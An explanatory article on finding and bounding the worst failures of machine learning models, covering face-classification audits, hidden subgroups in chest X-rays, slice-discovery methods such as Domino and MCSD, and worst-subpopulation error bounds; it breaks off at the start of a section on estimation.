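# Finding the Worst Failures of Machine Learning Models, and Proving Their Absence

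## Average performance, worst cases, and what searching and proving can each show

A machine learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples. Its developers usually judge it by its average performance on a test set, which contains examples they kept out of training. That average can be high even if the model fails badly on one group of people, on one input, or once in a million answers. Some researchers search for such failures, while others try to prove that a model has none or that it fails no more often than a stated rate.

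In one of the best-known cases, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and the China-based company Face++, that classify the person in a photograph as male or female. Existing test sets measured performance on darker skin poorly, because lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of the subjects in one and 86.2% in another. So Buolamwini and Gebru collected portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist assigned each face a skin type. The table gives the share of faces each product misclassified.

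| | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |
| Share of the test set | 100% | 21.3% | 25.0% | 23.3% | 30.3% |

Image quality might explain the gap, since the European portraits were generally sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at the South African portraits, which had resolution comparable to the European ones and a wide range of skin types. In this subset, Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. Later audits found that the gap could shrink quickly but had not gone away. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reported that all three companies had cut their errors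 on darker-skinned women by August 2018, while Amazon's product, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.37% of them.

### Average loss, group loss and worst loss

Write $m(x)$ for the model's output on an input $x$, $y$ for the correct answer, and $\ell(m(x), y)$ for the loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The average loss over a population $D$ is

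$$L_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\ell(m(x), y)],$$

which means: draw cases at random from the population and take the mean of their losses. With the 0-or-1 loss this is the error rate. The loss of a subpopulation $g$ is the same mean over cases from $g$ alone:

$$L_g = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_g}\,[\ell(m(x), y)].$$

The worst loss over a set $S$ involves no averaging. It is the largest loss that any single member of the set produces (strictly a supremum, the smallest number that no loss in the set exceeds):

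$$L_{\text{worst}}(S) = \sup_{(x,y)\in S} \ell(m(x), y).$$

If every member of the population belongs to exactly one subpopulation, the average loss is the sum of the subpopulations' losses, each weighted by its share of the population. For IBM's product that gives 0.213 × 34.7 + 0.250 × 12.0 + 0.233 × 7.1 + 0.303 × 0.3, or about 12.1%, the figure in the first column. The weights come from the test set, so the average can change even if the model does not. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark that Buolamwini and Gebru examined, darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of the subjects and lighter-skinned men 59.4%. With the same four error rates, IBM's average error on that mix of faces would have been about 5%.

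If we don't know what mixture of people a model will serve, we can measure its loss on the worst possible mixture. That mixture always consists entirely of the worst group, so it is enough to compute $\max_g L_g$. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) use this fact in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. One of their test cases was a collection of bird photographs in which waterbirds mostly appeared against water and landbirds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. On new images, a standard image classifier averaged 97.3% accuracy but reached only 60.0% on its worst group. Its training accuracy did not reveal this problem, because it was 100% in every group.

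The maximum is taken only over groups that somebody has defined, and a group can contain a smaller group on which the model does worse. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) describes an experiment on the same bird data in which the mix of species within the smallest group changed. One training method had done slightly better than its rivals on the original data, but its worst-group accuracy fell by more than a third after the change.

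Some current products still perform well on average but unevenly across groups. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly tests face-matching software, which decides whether two photographs show the same person. According to Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026), SenseTime's algorithm for the September 2026 round rose into the top five in two border-control tests, but its errors were less evenly spread across demographic groups than the median algorithm's.

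### Single inputs, subpopulations and rare outputs

A model fails on a single input when it gives the wrong output for that input every time. Researchers have made many such inputs by changing an image's pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Running the model once is enough to confirm the failure.

A single error doesn't show that a model fails on a subpopulation, because even a good model gets some members of every group wrong. The evidence is the group's error rate, and its precision depends on how many members of the group are in the test set. *Gender Shades* included about 270 darker-skinned women, enough to estimate IBM's 34.7% error rate for them to within roughly six percentage points either way. Chance cannot plausibly explain the gap between that rate and the 0.3% for lighter-skinned men. If nobody has recorded who belongs to a group, as often happens with patients in medical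 image collections, its error rate can't be calculated until somebody finds the group.

Rare outputs are a problem of models that answer at random. A language model writes by drawing one fragment of a word after another from a probability distribution, so it can answer a question harmlessly a thousand times and dangerously the next time. The quantity to measure for an input $x$ is

$$p(x) = \Pr[\,Y \in B \mid x\,],$$

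the probability that the output $Y$ falls in a set $B$ of unacceptable outputs. Suppose this probability is one in a million for every request, and a service answers ten million requests a day. It will produce about ten unacceptable outputs daily. A developer who tried 1,000 requests before release would have had a 99.9% chance of seeing none.

### What a failed search is worth

A single counterexample, however it was found, refutes the claim that a model never fails on a set $S$, and a sceptic can check it by running the model. A search that finds no failures proves the claim only if it covered every member of $S$. An incomplete search gives measurable support only if someone can calculate how likely it was to miss a failure.

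Checking every possible input is rarely feasible. A grey image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades has $256^{10{,}000}$ possible versions, a number with more than 24,000 digits. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) describes a second obstacle, which is that the searcher would have to know which of these images are realistic inputs and the right answer for each, and the right answers are what the model is supposed to learn. The usual solution is to search only around an input whose correct answer is already known, within a neighbourhood small enough that the answer cannot change. The result then applies only to the neighbourhoods searched.

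With random sampling, the chance of missing failures is easy to calculate. If a model fails on a fraction $p$ of a population, then $n$ independent random draws all miss the failures with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives roughly $3/n$, so $n$ draws without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. Microsoft's product made no errors on some 385 lighter-skinned men, which would put its true error rate on such men below about 0.8% if the 385 were a random sample of the men it will be used on. They were not, because the images were official portraits of members of parliament. Rare failures require much larger samples, and it takes about three million draws without a failure to support a rate below one in a million.

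Adversarial search uses the model's responses to choose what to try next, and it finds failures that random sampling would almost never hit. But unlike random sampling, it gives no formula for interpreting a search that finds nothing. Uesato and colleagues call the difference between the true worst-case loss and the worst loss a given search finds the model's "obscurity" to that search. A model can score well because it has few failures or because that search has trouble reaching them, and the score does not distinguish the two. Uesato and colleagues retested several published defences against small pixel changes using a different search method. One defence that had kept 75% accuracy in their rerun of the original evaluation dropped to 0%. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that most papers proposing such defences "are quickly shown to be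 incorrect".

Searching and proving therefore approach the worst loss from opposite sides:

$$L_{\text{found}} \;\le\; L_{\text{worst}}(S) \;\le\; L_{\text{proven}}.$$

Any search, however weak, gives a lower bound on the model's worst loss on $S$, because the worst loss is at least as large as the worst one found. A proof gives an upper bound. Better searches raise the lower bound and better proofs reduce the upper bound, and the gap that remains is the uncertainty about the worst loss.

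### Specifications, verifiers and access

A proof needs an exact statement, called a specification, which consists of a set of inputs and a property that the outputs must have on that set. An example is "For every image that differs from this photograph by at most 2 of 255 brightness steps in each pixel, the output is 'cat'." A specification can also concern rates, for example that the error is below 5% in each of four groups. A certificate is a proof or statistical bound showing that the specification holds, or that it fails no more often than a stated rate.

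A verifier is a program that takes a model and a specification and returns a proof, a counterexample or "unknown". It is sound if everything it declares proven is true, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every question. Neither property is much use alone, because a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound, and one that declared every specification proven would be complete.

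Many practical verifiers are sound but incomplete because finding the exact worst loss is too hard. They instead solve an easier problem, called a relaxation, whose answer is guaranteed to be at least as bad as the true worst loss. If even that answer is acceptable, the specification holds. If it is not, the model may really fail or the relaxation may be too loose, and the result does not distinguish between these cases. Uesato and colleagues describe training methods that aim to keep the relaxation's answer close to the true worst loss, so that the model is easier to certify.

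What anyone can search for or prove also depends on their access to the model. Buolamwini and Gebru could see only the models' outputs. They submitted photographs and received labels, along with confidence scores from IBM, and none of the companies said what data it had trained on. This access was enough to measure error rates by group. It is also enough for adversarial search. A searcher can make small random changes to an input, observe how the output changes, and estimate which direction of change makes the model do worse. They can also find failures in a similar model that they do have and try them on the target.

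A searcher who has the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour, can compute exactly which direction to change an input in to push the model towards failure. This is usually faster than estimating the direction from outputs, but some models give misleading directions, and Uesato and colleagues broke several defences by ignoring the computed direction and using an estimate instead. Weights matter more for proof. A finite number of queries doesn't show what the model does on untried inputs, so outputs alone cannot establish that it never fails on a large set, unless something about its construction limits how much its answers can change from one input to the next. Statistical bounds on a failure rate, however, need only outputs and a fair sample of inputs.

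Even a sound verifier with full access proves only the specification, which may leave out something people care about. British police use face-search software to compare images of unknown suspects with about 19 million photographs of people taken in custody. A natural requirement is that the search returns the suspect if his photograph is among them. The National Physical Laboratory tested this, and the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports that the software returned the true match in over 99% of searches at the setting police use. A mathematical proof of the same statement would have the same gap as this test, because the requirement does not cover the other people whom the search returns.

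The facial recognition software wrongly matched people from some groups more often than others. In tests at what Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* calls "a lower accuracy setting", searches that should have returned nobody produced a match for 0.04% of white subjects, 4% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of Black subjects. The Home Office acknowledged that the software was also more likely to wrongly include some groups at the setting police use, "in a limited set of circumstances". Trained staff check every match by eye, and the Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm that it says can run without significant demographic variation. The pattern was predictable, because NIST had reported in 2019 that wrongful matches often varied between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. Missed matches often varied by factors below 3, so a specification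 about missed matches covers the kind of error that differs less between groups.

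## Finding unlabelled weak subgroups in chest X-rays

Medical image collections rarely have labels as detailed as the skin types in *Gender Shades*. A single label such as "lung cancer" covers tumours that differ in density and position. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) use the term "hidden stratification" for the presence of unrecognised subgroups like these in a dataset.

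The main example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in which air gets into the space between the lung and the chest wall. An untreated pneumothorax can be fatal. The common treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 images from 30,805 patients, has labels for 14 conditions, including pneumothorax, but none for drains.

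Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a public copy of a well-known classifier trained on this collection. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and found that many of the collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) it had missed had no drain. Luke Oakden-Rayner, himself a radiologist, then labelled the test images by hand and found that about 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain.

A common measure of such classifiers is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). It equals the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen image with the condition than to a randomly chosen image without it, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. The classifier's AUC for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. That means it ranked an image with a collapsed lung below an image without one 6% of the time if the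 collapsed lung had a drain and 23% of the time if it did not. When the classifier flagged a collapsed lung, it was correct for 90% of images with a drain and 60% of images without. Some of this last difference would exist even for a model that ignored drains, because collapsed lungs are more common among patients with drains.

Patients with a drain are already receiving treatment. A detector would be most useful for patients whose collapsed lung no doctor has noticed yet, and the classifier did much worse on them than it did overall. The classifier had probably learned to look for the drain, which appeared in most of the positive examples and is easier to see than the thin edge of a collapsed lung. The comparison doesn't prove this, because doctors often leave small collapses undrained, and small collapses are harder to see anyway.

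### Three ways to measure a hidden subgroup

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of measuring such subgroups. They call the most direct one schema completion. Someone writes a fuller list of labels in advance and uses it to label the test set, which is much smaller than the training set. They applied this method to a Royal Adelaide Hospital hip-fracture detector with a nearly perfect AUC of 0.994, and to a model that sorts limb X-rays into normal and abnormal. The method covers only the subgroups the list's author thought of, and a new treatment or disease can make the list obsolete.

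In error auditing, an auditor looks through the model's mistakes for a pattern, then labels only the subgroup that looks suspicious. The radiologist found the missing drains this way. Auditing takes less work than labelling everything, but it depends on what the auditor notices, and a rare subgroup may produce too few errors to reveal a pattern.

The table gives the results from both methods. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues summarise them as performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subgroups.

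| Task | Measure | All cases | Subgroup | Subgroup result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | AUC | 0.87 | With a drain | 0.94 |
| | | | Without a drain | 0.77 |
| Hip fracture | Share of fractures detected | 98.1% | Subtle fractures | 90.0% |
| | | | Fractures of the neck of the thigh bone | 91.1% |
| Abnormal limb | AUC | 0.91 | Metal hardware | 0.98 |
| | | | Degenerative joint disease | 0.76 |

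The hip-fracture test set had only 38 subtle fractures, so the 90.0% depends on about four missed cases, although the difference from the overall rate was statistically significant. The gap for degenerative joint disease is larger but probably harmless, because the disease is rarely urgent or unexpected. That gap may also come partly from bad labels. A radiologist's review of the limb images showed that the original labels had marked only 60% of the joint-disease cases as abnormal, compared with 92% of the fractures.

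The third method uses an algorithm to propose the subgroups. Before a neural network makes its final decision, it turns each image into a list of numbers, and images that it treats alike get similar lists. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped these lists with k-means, a standard algorithm that divides points into $k$ clusters around $k$ centres. They ran it with two to five clusters and looked for a pair that were far apart and had very different error rates. This worked well for collapsed lungs, where drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error cluster and 84% in the low-error one. But on the limb X-rays, the two clusters had similar shares of metal hardware (29% and 26%) and joint disease (12% and 8%), so an analyst would have learned little about either subgroup from the clusters alone.

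### Domino

With k-means, a person has to work out what the images in a cluster have in common. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) automated that step too. It is a slice discovery method, which means it searches a dataset for groups on which the model does worse than elsewhere and whose members share a feature that a person can name. It needs a labelled dataset and the model's predictions on it, but not the model's weights.

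Domino first turns every image into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar images close together. Unlike in the k-means experiment, the embedding comes from a separate model trained on images paired with text. This training puts images and text in the same space, with each image near its own description. For ordinary photographs, Domino uses CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images with text. For chest X-rays, Eyuboglu and colleagues trained their own versions on images and radiologists' reports from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

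The next step divides the images into clusters with a mixture model, a statistical model that treats the data as a blend of several groups. Each group has a typical region of the embedding space, a typical mix of correct labels and a typical mix of predictions. Write $z_i$ for the embedding of image $i$, $y_i$ for its correct label, $m(x_i)$ for the model's prediction and $S_j$ for membership of group $j$. Domino chooses the groups that maximise

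$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_{j=1}^{25} P(S_j)\; P(z_i \mid S_j)\; P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\; P(m(x_i) \mid S_j)^{\gamma}.$$

The factor with $z_i$ favours groups whose images look alike. The factors with $y_i$ and $m(x_i)$ favour groups whose images have the same correct label and the same prediction, such as images of collapsed lungs that the model classified as healthy. The exponent $\gamma$ sets the weight of the labels and predictions relative to appearance, and Eyuboglu and colleagues used $\gamma = 10$. Domino returns the groups among the 25 whose predictions differ most from their correct labels.

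Finally, Domino describes each cluster in words. It averages the embeddings in the cluster and subtracts the average embedding of the cluster's most common class. The result is a direction that represents how the cluster differs from a typical member of that class. Domino then searches a large collection of phrases for the one whose embedding lies furthest in this direction. For the X-rays, the phrases came from physicians' reports.

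Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings*, a plain-language account by Domino's developers, describes applying Domino to a popular photograph classifier. Domino returned one cluster of cars photographed from the inside and another of racing cars. An autonomous-vehicle company might not care about either cluster, but a sports broadcaster would care about the racing cars.

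### A benchmark with known answers

Examples like these show what a method found but not what it missed. As Stanford AI Lab points out, nobody usually knows every slice on which a model does badly, so nobody can count the misses. Eyuboglu and colleagues solved this by building models with known weaknesses. They took datasets with detailed labels, altered the training data so that a model would probably do badly on one labelled group, and kept the model if its accuracy on that group was at least 10 percentage points lower than elsewhere. This produced 1,235 test settings, of which 984 used photographs, 221 used chest X-rays and 30 used recordings of brain activity. They planted weaknesses of three types:

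- **Rare slices** (202 settings). One kind of image makes up only 1% to 10% of its class in the training data.
- **Correlated slices** (706 settings). The feature to be predicted tends to occur together with another one, as a collapsed lung does with a drain. The model does badly where the two come apart.
- **Mislabelled slices** (327 settings). Up to 30% of the labels in one group are wrong.

To score a method, Eyuboglu and colleagues take the ten images that it places most firmly in a discovered slice and count how many belong to the planted one. This share is the precision at ten. If $x_{(1)}, \dots, x_{(10)}$ are the ten images and $S^*$ is the planted slice, then

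$$P_{10} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{r=1}^{10} \mathbf{1}[x_{(r)} \in S^*],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The best match among the discovered slices counts. Their formal definition of success is that the precision exceeds some threshold, so the share of slices found depends on where the threshold lies. The score also ignores coverage. A method can get all ten images right and still leave most of the slice outside its cluster.

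Domino found 36% of the planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On the photographs, its top description was the planted slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of settings, depending on the type of weakness.

The benchmark also helps to explain the mixed k-means results. On photographs, the tested model's embeddings gave a precision at ten almost 15 percentage points lower than CLIP's, though the gap was much smaller for correlated slices. A model that relies on drains has to represent them internally, so its embeddings separate images with drains from images without, but they need not represent a feature that the model has failed to learn.

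On correlated slices in photographs, Domino's mixture model scored lower than the simplest alternative, which sorts images by correct label and prediction. This puts all the missed cases in one group and all the false alarms in another. The collapsed lungs without a drain are a correlated slice, and the radiologist found them by looking through such a group. Domino did better on rare and mislabelled slices, where its mixture model scored about twice as high as the next-best method on photographs.

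### What an empty result is worth

Domino missed 64% of the slices that Eyuboglu and colleagues had planted. In practice it always returns some clusters, so an empty result means that somebody went through them and could not confirm a weak group. Suppose that a model has a weak slice with probability $q$, that the search finds such a slice with probability $d$, and that it never raises a false alarm. After an empty result, the probability that the model has a weak slice is

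$$\frac{q(1-d)}{1-qd}.$$

With $q = 50\%$ and $d = 36\%$, this probability is 39%. A developer who thought there was a 50% chance of a weak slice before the search should still think one fairly likely after the search finds none. To bring the probability below 5%, the search would have to find about 95% of weak slices.

The 36% figure may be too low. A model trained on altered data can also have weaknesses that nobody planted, and if a search finds one of those instead of the planted one, the benchmark counts it as a miss. To check this, Eyuboglu and colleagues simulated models whose errors outside the planted slice were random. Scores on these models were often higher, although the simulated weaknesses were also more severe.

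There are also reasons to think a real search would do worse. Every planted slice corresponds to a label that somebody had already chosen to record, and the models' accuracy had to be at least 10 points lower on it. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that slices were harder to discover when the planted effect was weak, and that rare slices were the hardest type. This matters in medicine because, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues note, serious diseases are usually less common than mild ones. No search of a dataset can find a group of patients who are missing from it. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like Domino could give users "a false sense of security", and recommend testing on accurately labelled, representative data as well. Another option is to bound a model's error on every subpopulation above a given size, whether or not anyone can name it.

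### Do people draw the right conclusion from a slice?

Researchers who plant a slice know what its images have in common, but for a real model somebody has to look at the images in a cluster and decide what they share. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), tested whether people get this right. They trained a model to detect objects in everyday photographs and planted no errors. Then they ran Domino and a similar method, PlaneSpot, on photographs of aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Each method produced 20 slices. For comparison, the researchers made another 20 groups by picking at random from the photographs in which the model had missed the object.

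Fifteen computer science students with some machine learning experience each looked at 12 groups without knowing how the researchers had made them. For each group, they saw 20 images and wrote a hypothesis about where the model does badly, such as "broccoli on pizza". This gave 180 hypotheses, three for each of the 60 groups.

Johnson and colleagues then checked the hypotheses on a new sample of images. They used CLIP to rank photographs of the object by how well each matched the description, and confirmed up to 40 matches by eye. A hypothesis counted as correct if the model's accuracy on these images was at least 20 percentage points lower than on the object in general. They could not find 15 matching images for 44 of the 180 hypotheses, so the results cover the remaining 136. The excluded hypotheses may well have described the rarer groups.

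Of the hypotheses based on Domino's slices, 73% were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for the random groups of errors. Only Domino's improvement over the random groups was statistically significant. Even with Domino, more than a quarter of the hypotheses were wrong, and a developer who acted on one of these might spend money collecting photographs of a situation that the model already handles well.

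Johnson and colleagues found no sign that users can recognise a wrong hypothesis by how poorly it fits the slice. They asked each participant to mark which of the 20 images fitted the hypothesis. For slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, the number of fitting images had almost no correlation with whether the hypothesis was correct (0.06, on a scale from −1 to 1). Among hypotheses that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses about slices from the two methods.

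The reason is probably that the methods look for similar images that the model gets wrong. If a model gets most photographs of trains in snow right but a few wrong, a method can collect the mistakes into a slice that looks coherent. People who see the slice will conclude that snow is the problem, because it leaves out the many snowy trains that the model got right.

Participants also disagreed. The three people who saw each slice from Domino or PlaneSpot all gave the same explanation for only 25% of the slices, and gave three different ones for 30%. Radiologists looking at X-rays might agree more often than students looking at photographs, but the study did not test this. With X-rays too, a slice only suggests a hypothesis, and confirming it requires measuring the model's error on a representative sample of images that fit the description. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this when they labelled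 the whole test set for drains, including the cases that the classifier got right.

### Newer methods, on planted and unknown failures

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, made coherence something that an algorithm can maximise directly. Their method, MCSD, links each image to the images with the most similar embeddings. A slice is compact if its members have many links to one another. Let $q_{ij}$ be 1 if image $j$ is among the nearest neighbours of image $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $\ell_i$ be the model's loss on image $i$. The algorithm gives each of the $n$ images a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 so as to maximise

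$$\sum_{i} w_i\,\ell_i \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i,j} w_i\,w_j\,q_{ij}, \qquad \text{with } \sum_i w_i \le \alpha n.$$

The left-hand sum increases when more weight is on images the model does badly on, and the sum after $\lambda$ increases when more weight is on images that are neighbours. The limit $\alpha n$ keeps the slice within a chosen share of the data. The images with the largest weights form the slice.

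Yu and colleagues tested MCSD on 886 settings from Domino's benchmark, all of which use photographs with planted slices. The table gives the precision at ten. Spotlight is an earlier method that searches for regions of high loss.

| Method | Correlated slices | Rare slices | Mislabelled slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |
| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
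| MCSD | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |

MCSD improved on Domino by about 9 to 11 percentage points for every type of slice. In this rerun, Domino scored highest on rare slices, which Eyuboglu and colleagues had found hardest, so a method's weaknesses on one set of tests don't reliably predict its weaknesses on another.

They also ran the method on models in which nobody had planted a weakness. One of these classified patients as ill or healthy from X-rays in CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 images from 65,240 patients. It correctly classified 91.0% of the healthy patients, but only 63.3% of those in the slice that MCSD found. In a random sample from this slice, every X-ray was taken from the left side. Among ill patients, accuracy was 45.5% overall and 31.5% in the corresponding slice, where the sampled images were all frontal. Most chest X-rays are frontal, so that description covers much of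 the collection and does little to explain the errors.

The left-side X-rays look more informative, but the 63.3% is the model's accuracy on images that the algorithm chose partly because the model did badly on them. Its accuracy on all left-side X-rays of healthy patients could be much higher. Yu and colleagues also judge these case studies mainly by compactness, which MCSD is designed to maximise, but in the user study by Johnson and colleagues, coherent slices were no more likely than others to lead to a correct hypothesis. The scores on planted slices are better evidence because they don't depend on compactness.

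MCSD needs only the loss on each example, so it also works on tasks other than classification. When applied to a pedestrian detector for driving scenes, it returned a slice of night-time images. Yu and colleagues also applied it to written comments, and other researchers have used slices to compare language models.

Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, object that Domino's descriptions come from a separate model. A phrase may fit the images in a slice and have nothing to do with why the tested model failed on them. Their method works on concept bottleneck models, which first predict a list of concepts that a person can understand, such as "medium size" or "lake background", and then use only those predictions to choose a label. CB-SLICE changes each concept prediction in turn and measures how far the final answer moves. If the model gives concept $i$ a probability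 of $\hat c_i$, the score of the concept is

$$T_i = (1-\hat c_i)\, D(\hat y_{i=0}\,\|\,\hat y) + \hat c_i\, D(\hat y_{i=1}\,\|\,\hat y),$$

where $\hat y$ is the model's original distribution over labels, $\hat y_{i=0}$ and $\hat y_{i=1}$ are its distributions with the concept switched off and on, and $D$ measures how different two distributions are. CB-SLICE keeps the concepts with the highest scores, clusters the misclassified images by their predictions for these concepts, and describes each cluster by the concepts that do most to hold it together.

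Konforti and colleagues tested CB-SLICE on four image datasets with known weaknesses, including the photographs of waterbirds and landbirds that Sagawa and colleagues had used. None of the datasets contained X-rays. CB-SLICE's precision at ten ranged from 0.78 to 1.00, compared with 0.41 to 0.86 for Domino on the same models. It also found failures that nobody had planted, such as a model's tendency, when adding two handwritten digits, to read a 3 on the right as a 2. The researchers could judge these failures only by inspecting them, because there was no correct answer to score them against.

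The high scores depend on somebody supplying the list of concepts. In the four tests, the list included the features behind the known biases, such as the background of the bird photographs. A hospital that used CB-SLICE on a model that detects collapsed lungs would find the drain problem easily if "chest drain" were on its list. Otherwise, the method would have to describe the failure using the other concepts on the list.

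*Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces CAPRA, which also depends on a list drawn up in advance. It addresses a different problem, where hospitals know which groups they want to check but have no record of who belongs to them. CAPRA uses a set of models to estimate features such as a patient's age and sex, or the angle of the X-ray, from the image. It then corrects the estimated probabilities using a small set of patients whose details are on record. A developer can use the corrected probabilities to estimate error rates by group, or to train a new model to do better on the worst groups.

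To test the effect on training, Li and colleagues used real groups in real data rather than planted ones, but they had also chosen the groups beforehand. On CheXpert, where the task was to detect fluid around the lungs, they added CAPRA's groups to five existing training methods. Accuracy on the worst group rose by 1.9 to 13.3 percentage points for four of them and fell by 3.2 points for the fifth, DFR, which retrains only a network's last layer. DFR without CAPRA had the highest worst-group accuracy overall, at 77.7%. Li and colleagues say the benefit for training depends on the type of image.

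In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) look for weak subgroups without using a list of groups or an embedding. They argue that neural networks learn to ignore small differences in how a machine took or processed an image, so clustering by embedding can hide failures that those differences cause. They instead use a Fourier transform, which breaks an image into waves of different widths, to measure how much of each image consists of broad, smooth shapes and how much of fine detail and noise. A standard algorithm then clusters the images by these measurements.

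Halimi and colleagues trained models to recognise three lung conditions on CheXpert and tested them on images from CheXpert and three other collections, without planting any weakness. The worst of several small clusters would look weak by chance even if a model were equally good everywhere, so they compared their clusters with random ones of the same sizes and with the same mix of ill and healthy patients. For all three conditions, the AUC varied more between their clusters than between the random ones, in some cases nearly twice as much. When they clustered the three outside collections separately, almost every combination of collection and condition had one cluster on which the model did markedly worse.

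Images with unusual profiles were a less reliable warning sign. Halimi and colleagues pooled the images that did not fit into any cluster of at least ten. The models often did much worse than average on this group, but they did better than average for two of the three conditions in PadChest, a Spanish collection. Halimi and colleagues could not readily explain the differences in performance by anything visible in the images or by the patients' demographics. The weak clusters are therefore subpopulations that nobody has yet been able to describe. A hospital could send the images in them to a radiologist for a second look, but a developer would not know which patients to collect more images from.

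## Bounding the error of the worst subpopulation of a given size

A search for weak slices can miss some, as Domino missed most of the slices its developers had planted. A developer could instead try to bound the model's error on every subpopulation that makes up at least, say, 20% of the population, without knowing which one is worst. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) shows how to estimate such a bound from a test set. The method first appeared in a shorter conference paper in 2021, and the full version was later published in *Mathematics of Operations Research*.

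### The worst share of a population

The method starts with a choice of attributes, written $Z$, such as age, sex and region. The expected loss of people with attributes $z$ is

$$\mu(z) = \mathbb{E}[\,\ell(m(X), Y) \mid Z = z\,].$$

With the 0-or-1 loss, this is the error rate among people who share those attributes. A subpopulation here is any selection of people that uses $Z$ alone. It can include everyone with a given combination of attributes or a random fraction of them. If $\mathcal{Q}_\alpha$ is the set of all such subpopulations that make up at least a share $\alpha$ of the population, the worst average loss among them is

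$$W_\alpha = \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}_\alpha} \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim Q}[\mu(Z)].$$

The worst subpopulation consists of the people with the highest expected loss, so we can find it by sorting people by $\mu(Z)$ and taking them from the top until they make up a share $\alpha$. This avoids searching the infinite set of subpopulations. $W_\alpha$ is the mean of $\mu(Z)$ over the people selected.

Suppose the attributes divide a population into five cells of equal size, with error rates of 2%, 3%, 5%, 10% and 30%.

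| Minimum share $\alpha$ | Worst subpopulation | Its error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Everyone | 10% |
| 40% | The two worst cells | 20% |
| 30% | The worst cell and half of the next | 23.3% |
| 20% | The worst cell | 30% |

For shares below 20% the answer stays at 30%, because the attributes cannot separate people within a cell.

Li, Namkoong and Xia compute the same quantity from what optimisation theorists call its dual form:

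$$W_\alpha = \inf_{\eta}\left\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu(Z)-\eta)_+\big]\right\},$$

where $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. Every threshold $\eta$ gives a valid upper bound. A subpopulation's average loss is at most $\eta$ plus its average excess over $\eta$. Since the subpopulation makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the population, that excess is at most $1/\alpha$ times the average excess in the whole population. The best threshold is the expected loss at the edge of the tail. In the example with $\alpha = 30\%$, this is 10%. Only the worst cell exceeds it, by 20 points, which averages 4 points over the whole population. Dividing by 0.3 and adding 10 gives 23.3% again. Investors use the same formula, under the name conditional value-at-risk, to describe a portfolio's losses in its worst outcomes.

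A developer who cannot choose a share can instead set the highest acceptable loss and find the smallest $\alpha$ at which $W_\alpha$ does not exceed it. Li, Namkoong and Xia call this share a certificate of robustness. If the limit in the example were 20%, the certificate would be 40%, meaning that every subpopulation with at least 40% of the people has an error rate of at most 20%.

### Estimating it from a test set

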